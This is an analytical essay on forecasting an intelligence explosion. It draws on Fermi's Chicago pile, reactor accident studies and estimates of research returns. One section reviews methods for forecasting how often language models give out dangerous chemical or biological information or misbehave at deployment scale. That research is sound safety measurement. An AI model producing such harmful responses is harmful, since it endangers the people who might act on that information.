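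Forecasts also depend on how the event is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better than people, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some definitions of an intelligence explosion require years of progress within months, while others include any sustained rise in the growth rate, so two forecasters could watch the same events and disagree about who had been right.

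Independent checks are rare. Single teams produce most of the influential models, and Sarma and colleagues found no systematic effort to reproduce them, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model did some of this work and found mistakes, but it depended on one writer's initiative. The survey recommends permanent funding for such checks at institutions independent of the companies whose future they forecast.

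Sarma and colleagues argue that planners should treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. They note that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. This approach helps when there are few scenarios and preparation is cheap. But planners still use rough probabilities to choose the scenarios. They leave out most imaginable disasters, including Narayanan and Kapoor's alien landing, because they consider them too improbable.

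Finally, forecasts can change what they predict. The survey's example is Moore's Law, which became a target that chip companies worked to meet. A warning can instead help prevent the event it predicts. If a forecaster gives an explosion an 80% chance, and governments respond by slowing AI development enough to prevent it, the forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.64, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%. The survey recommends conditional forecasts, which state what would happen under a particular policy. A forecast that assumes no slowdown isn't scored if governments impose one, which protects the forecaster in this case but leaves even fewer outcomes for checking forecasts.

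## Which predictions scarce data can still support

To date an intelligence explosion, a forecaster needs a starting point, a growth law and values for its parameters, and an error in any of them can move the answer by years. Some other predictions need less. Yudkowsky described three verdicts that a model might support before anyone has seen an explosion:

- **Definitely not.** The outcome would require growth curves that contradict the historical record, or that bend for no known reason as soon as they leave the observed range.
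- **Definitely.** Nearly all the models that fit the record give this outcome, without further adjustment, across almost all of their credible intervals.
- **Nobody can know.** The outcome varies strongly with quantities that nobody has a way to find out.

### AI that stops at the human level

Yudkowsky's example of a "definitely not" is the prediction that AI will advance to the human level and then stop. If progress were steady up to that level and then stopped, the change would need an explanation, and he saw none.

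Chan and colleagues note that AI developers have relied heavily on internet text and expert demonstrations, and that people may struggle to demonstrate anything useful to a system that is better than they are. This dependence on human teachers could slow progress near the human level. In mathematics and coding, developers have got around this limit by letting models make their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. AI systems have already beaten human experts at some research tasks, such as predicting, in some situations, which research ideas will work. The limit may still matter in biology, where feedback is slower and more expensive.

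Another argument for a ceiling is that the world is hard to predict. Errors accumulate, and looking further ahead can take exponentially more measurement and computation. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that such limits exist but doubts that people are close to them. In one forecasting project, the best participants predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. If people differ this much, ordinary human performance is not the limit. The "definitely not" is therefore well supported as an answer to whether progress will generally halt at the human level, but less so as an answer to whether it will slow in particular fields.

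### The date of arrival

Yudkowsky uses the arrival time of advanced AI as his example of something "nobody can know". In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of the human brain and used Moore's Law to predict when computers would match it. Supercomputers reached that level in 2008, several years earlier than he predicted, but human-level AI did not appear. Yudkowsky comments that "a predictable number times an unpredictable number is an unpredictable number", and Moravec could predict only the speed of computers, not how much speed AI would need.

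This is slightly too pessimistic about hardware. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold uncertainty about how much AI requires means only ten doublings, or 15 years, of uncertainty about when it will be available. But AI also needs the right software, which has no comparable schedule.

Yudkowsky concluded in 2013 that nobody knew even the decade of an intelligence explosion. In a footnote, he credits the researcher Katja Grace with the fair objection that an outcome can depend on unknowable quantities and still correlate with something people can observe. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic provided such an observation in 2026, and some forecasters then named a year. Others saw the same estimate and still expected full automation around 2040. The date may become easier to predict as it gets closer, but the prediction will then be less useful.

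Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone would get strong data on whether smarter researchers are worth more to an AI project than a thousand times as much computing power. That doubt has held up, since Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of how easily labour can replace experimental compute, 2.58 and −0.10, fall on opposite sides of the threshold that matters.

### Antipredictions

Knowing little about a quantity can be a reason to doubt a precise forecast of it. If the quantity could lie anywhere in a very wide range, it probably doesn't lie in any particular narrow part of that range. Yudkowsky calls this kind of conclusion an antiprediction.

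Suppose a forecaster knows only that the step from AI that matches human researchers to AI far beyond them will take between a day and a century. A government's plan works only if the step takes between four months and three years. The table shows the probabilities under two priors that represent the forecaster's ignorance.

| Duration of the step | Equal weight on every tenfold range | Equal weight on every year |
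|---|---|---|
| Under 4 months | 46% | 0.3% |
| 4 months to 3 years | 21% | 2.7% |
| Over 3 years | 33% | 97% |

The plan probably fails under both priors, so the antiprediction holds despite the change of scale. But the priors disagree sharply about how it fails. Sotala found no meaningful lower limit on how long the step might take, and considers days or weeks plausible. This is a reason not to rule out a very fast step, but it doesn't help a forecaster choose between a probability of 46% and one of 0.3%.

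Antipredictions can also fail when some mechanism keeps a quantity in the narrow range. Ord explains that economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case because a power law produces it only if the exponent is exactly 1. Someone who knew nothing else about the exponent would think exponential growth very unlikely, yet the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades. The economist Charles Jones proposed a mechanism in which ideas get harder to find but an exponentially growing population supplies more researchers, so technology grows exponentially for a range of exponents. Forecasters should therefore look for such a mechanism before using an antiprediction.

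### The Chicago pile

The 1942 nuclear reactor is the best example of correctly forecasting something that had never happened. In *Fermi on Chicago Pile-1*, Fermi recalled that the scientists first built and tested thirty piles too small to sustain a reaction.

The most important quantity was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. A reaction sustains itself when k reaches 1. Many neutrons escape from a small pile, so the team needed to work out what k would be in an infinitely large one. They put neutron sources near the bottom of a column of graphite and uranium and measured how quickly the neutron intensity fell with height. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, reports the results, which follow from the approximate formula

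k − 1 = L² × (2π²/a² − 1/b²)

Here a is the effective width of the column, b is the height over which the intensity falls by a factor of about 2.7, and L measures how far neutrons travel before something absorbs them. In one column, a was 256.9 cm, b was 62.74 cm and L² was 712 cm², which gives k = 1.032. Purer graphite raised k to 1.039, and uranium metal in place of uranium oxide raised it to about 1.07.

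These experiments showed that a pile of practical size should work, but they didn't determine the exact layer at which it would become critical. According to the U.S. government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. The design was deliberately generous, and the experiments had also put k slightly too low, by about 0.003 or 0.004 in Fermi's estimate.

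The team predicted the layer from measurements made during construction. Uranium gives off a few neutrons on its own, and a growing pile multiplies them. Every night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured its radioactivity, A. At the critical point A would become infinite, which is hard to extrapolate to, so they plotted R²/A, where R is the pile's effective radius. This quantity falls to zero at the same point. The last column of the table shows the result of extending a straight line through each pair of Fermi's measurements.

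| Layers | R²/A | Layer at which the line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 15 and 19 | 390 and 320 | 37 |
| 29 and 33 | 229 and 178 | 47 |
| 45 and 47 | 70 and 52 | 53 |
| 51 and 54 | 25 and 9.5 | 56 |

The early lines reach zero far too soon, and only the measurements close to the threshold give the right layer. Luckily, predicting the threshold too early was safer than predicting it too late. The team had also inserted strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, well before the critical layer.

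The US Army had to make other decisions before this precision was available. According to an account from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Army had acquired land in Tennessee and committed millions of dollars before the test. To make those decisions, it only needed to know that a chain reaction would probably work.

Knowing that k was above 1 also wasn't enough to predict how fast the reaction would grow. The finished pile had a k of 1.0006 and, in Yudkowsky's account, doubled its output every two minutes. Growth was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products, and the reaction could not grow without them. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had given the same k on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew about the delay, but someone who knew only k could have been wrong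 about the speed by a factor of a thousand.

### What could replace the neutron data

Fermi could learn from small piles because neutrons behave the same way in large ones, and because he had a theory for combining the measurements. For AI, the closest equivalent is probably scaling laws, which relate the computing power used in training to a model's performance. Researchers estimate them from many small training runs and extend them to large ones. But scaling laws don't describe how performance becomes research progress, which is the other half of the feedback loop.

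The returns to research effort, r, cover the other half, but most estimates of r come from the history of entire fields. This is like estimating k from the neutron output of one pile while its builders keep changing its size and materials. Repeated trials of AI agents on research tasks would give better estimates. But later AI systems may do research differently from today's, so these trials may be a less reliable guide than Fermi's small piles, which contained the same kinds of brick as his large one.

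Forecasters might still copy the method that Fermi's team used during construction. In the model of partly automated research, the long-run growth rate rises without limit as s, the effect of better software on research input, approaches its threshold. The reciprocal of that rate falls to zero in a straight line, so forecasters could plot it against s and extend the line to estimate the threshold, as Fermi's team did with R²/A.

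This plot would be much harder to use than Fermi's, though, because nobody can measure s well and growth has to settle after each change. Fermi's team could wait overnight, but in the model, with research inputs tripling every year and λ at 1, growth takes about 11 months to get most of the way to its new settled rate. If automation moves as fast as it did at Anthropic between March and August 2026, measured growth will lag behind it, and the plot will err in the dangerous direction by putting the threshold too late.

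### Breaking a rare event into common ones

Nuclear engineers later had to estimate the risk of accidents that had never happened. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 traced the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core, estimated the probability of each failure, and combined these probabilities. It put the risk of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

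An example with invented numbers shows why this needs less data. A plant loses outside power once every ten years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all power once in 100,000 years. Across a hundred such plants, a total loss would occur about once in a thousand years, but monthly tests of every generator would reveal about 24 failures a year.

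The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the generators fail independently. If one generator failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a flood, the plant loses all power about once in 9,300 years, 11 times as often as if they failed independently. A third generator with the same weakness would hardly help. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled most of the emergency generators at once.

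The same problem affects a forecast that breaks an intelligence explosion into conditions that must all hold. Suppose there are five, each with a 70% chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is 17% if they are independent and 70% if they always hold or fail together. Some dependence is likely, because an AI system that designs better experiments could ease shortages of computing power, data and time at once. Multiplying the separate probabilities would then underestimate the chance of an explosion.

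More fundamentally, some of the conditions have no failure rate. Engineers can test a generator thousands of times, but whether computing power will hold back automated research is a single unknown fact. Decomposition helps most with the parts that recur, such as how often an idea that works in a small training run also works in a large one.

In a related argument, Yudkowsky notes that developers keep building AI that combines intelligence and computation in new ways, and that no such system has started an intelligence explosion. By Laplace's rule, the next such system therefore has much less than an even chance of starting one, but over decades the chance that at least one will do so is much higher. Like the rule, this argument assumes that every trial is alike, which is doubtful.

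Yudkowsky's upper and lower bounds on how capable an AI must be to start an intelligence explosion are more robust. The upper bound is an AI as good at computer science as the mathematician John von Neumann, but running faster and in many copies. If it couldn't build a better AI, people couldn't either. The lower bound is the capability of the systems that have already failed to start an explosion, which is far higher now than it was in 2013. The bounds apply only if an explosion is possible.

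### Forecasting the rare behaviour of language models

AI developers face a smaller version of the problem when they release a language model. They may test it on thousands of queries, but users will send it billions, so the worst responses may never appear in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to forecast such responses from a small sample.

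They estimated the probability p that each query would produce a harmful response, rather than recording only whether it did. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses has some small p. They converted p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and minimums, suggests that each tenfold increase in the number of queries should raise the top score by about the same amount. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

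Suppose one query in 100 scores above −3 and one in 1,000 scores above −2. The line predicts that one in 100,000 will score above 0. In terms of probabilities, this means the worst query in a test of 1,000 produces a harmful response about 0.06% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 37% of the time.

The main tests measured whether models would give out dangerous information about chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell-shaped curve to all the scores. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

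| Forecast | Tail method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The tail method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. These results are impressive for such a small sample, although an average error of 1.7 means that some misses were very large.

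Later results are mixed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the worst-case risk in the rest and got a close match, but that extends the sample only slightly more than twofold. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, and its forecasts were too low for all eleven models. They point out that the test sample may lack a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test of a million will probably contain none, but ten billion prompts will contain about a hundred. If common prompts carry little information about the rare ones, no method can forecast the rare ones' risk from such a sample.

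Even where it works, the method needs many separate queries to one unchanging model, drawn from the same distribution as the queries the model will receive later. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when that distribution changes. An intelligence explosion is a single history in which each year depends on the last and the AI systems keep changing. The method could help a company forecast how often one version of its research agents will misbehave, but the company would have to start again with the next version.

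One part of Jones and colleagues' approach carries over to forecasting an intelligence explosion. They learned more by measuring how close each query came to failure than by counting failures. Forecasters can similarly learn more by measuring how much AI speeds up research than by observing another year without an explosion.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tried changing the models instead of the forecasting method, training them so that their worst failures would follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main tests. People could likewise make AI progress easier to predict by controlling it. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period. Like the cadmium strips, such a limit would leave time to measure between steps.

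### Conditional predictions

A forecaster can also predict what would happen if certain conditions held. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all the research, r stayed at its central estimates and no other bottleneck emerged, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. This result follows from the assumptions, so it doesn't require data from a past explosion.

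Ord's analysis helps identify which conditional predictions depend on the exact formula. Suppose software quality A grows at a rate f(A), where f is any positive function. If f(A)/A rises without limit as A grows, then A eventually outgrows every exponential. But there is an explosion time only if the total time to reach infinity, ∫ dA/f(A), is finite, which it isn't for Ord's A log A. Many changes to the formula would therefore overturn the prediction of an explosion time but not the prediction that progress would accelerate.

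Conditional predictions leave open whether the conditions hold. Chan and colleagues describe very uneven evidence:

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The automated workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find | Central estimates of r are above 1, but the data are limited |
| Computing power for experiments doesn't hold back progress | Mixed |
| Training data don't run out | New internet text will be too scarce to sustain even the current pace after 2028; models can generate their own data in some fields |
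| No task that resists automation holds back the rest | Indirect, from a theoretical model of sufficiently fast automation |
| Long training runs don't set the pace | No direct evidence |

The phrase "no other bottleneck" can also make a prediction impossible to refute. If AI did all the research and progress failed to accelerate, a defender could always blame an unlisted bottleneck. The prediction is testable only if forecasters write down a list of bottlenecks, like this one, in advance.

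### Testing Yudkowsky's yes

Yudkowsky concluded that an intelligence explosion would happen, reasoning that history rules out most regular growth curves that wouldn't produce one. By his own standard, a "definitely" requires nearly all plausible models to agree.

The main historical argument is that human evolution doesn't fit the "intelligence fizzle", in which each gain takes exponentially more effort. The table compares four possible curves relating the total effort so far (W) to the resulting capability (C), over two equal steps in C, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. In the last column, capability supplies the new effort.

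| Curve | Effort for the second step, relative to the first | Result of reinvestment |
|---|---|---|
| C = log₁₀ W | 10 | Gains shrink every year |
| C = √W | 1.7 | The same gain every year, so proportional growth slows |
| C = W | 1 | Exponential growth |
| C = W² | 0.8 | Explosion |

The evolutionary record is strong evidence against the first curve, but it doesn't show which of the other three is right. *Australopithecus* appeared roughly 4 million years ago, *Homo erectus* 2 million and *Homo sapiens* 0.3 million, so the second step took about 0.85 times as long as the first. At face value, this ratio falls between what the exponential and explosive curves predict. But nobody has a scale for measuring the intelligence of extinct species, and if the second step was only a little over half as large as the first, the square-root curve fits just as well.

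There is also a selection effect, because planets where evolution got stuck before producing intelligence have no one to record the failure. Yudkowsky acknowledges this effect and calls the short form of the argument greatly oversimplified, though a longer analysis reached roughly the same conclusion.

The second part of the defence is that people never reinvested the gains from farming, science or computers in larger or faster brains, while an AI could improve its own hardware and algorithms. This is a good reason to expect AI to progress faster than people did, but faster growth need not keep accelerating. Yudkowsky describes a rival stance that he calls "intelligence combustion" and attributes roughly to Hanson. In this view, AI gradually raises the economy to a higher growth rate, with doubling times of a month to a year. The record of exponential economic growth fits this stance at least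 as well. Other critics, including the AI researcher François Chollet, expect fundamental constraints or diminishing returns to prevent an explosion, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

Yudkowsky would trust a complicated model more if it had a simple version, such as "Smart minds build even smarter minds." But every AI could build a smarter successor without producing an explosion. Suppose the first successor is 10% better than its designer, and each later improvement is half the previous one. Every system is then smarter than the one that built it, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

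Events since 2013 have also made the fizzle scenario, in which AI would not be worth using in place of most skilled workers, less plausible. AI now writes most of the code at the companies that develop it. But AI speeds up research at first in both the combustion and explosion scenarios, so the speed-up that METR measured is little evidence for one over the other.

Current estimates of r are too uncertain to show that progress would definitely keep accelerating, so the formal answer is still Yudkowsky's "Dunno". Most of Ho and Whitfill's intervals include 1, and a shortage of experimental compute could prevent acceleration even if the favourable estimates are right.

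A weaker positive prediction comes closer to agreement. Suppose that full automation multiplies research labour by 1,000 while experimental compute stays fixed and accounts for two thirds of research input. With λ and β both at 1, progress at first becomes ten times as fast. It then slows, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the workforce. If software was doubling every 4.5 months before automation, progress that would have taken 22 months at that rate takes about nine, after which the pace falls below its pre-automation level. This is a large speed-up, but it hardly compresses years into months.

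Even a model with no lasting acceleration can predict a substantial temporary one. That prediction fails if extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, and one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates could not rule out this possibility.
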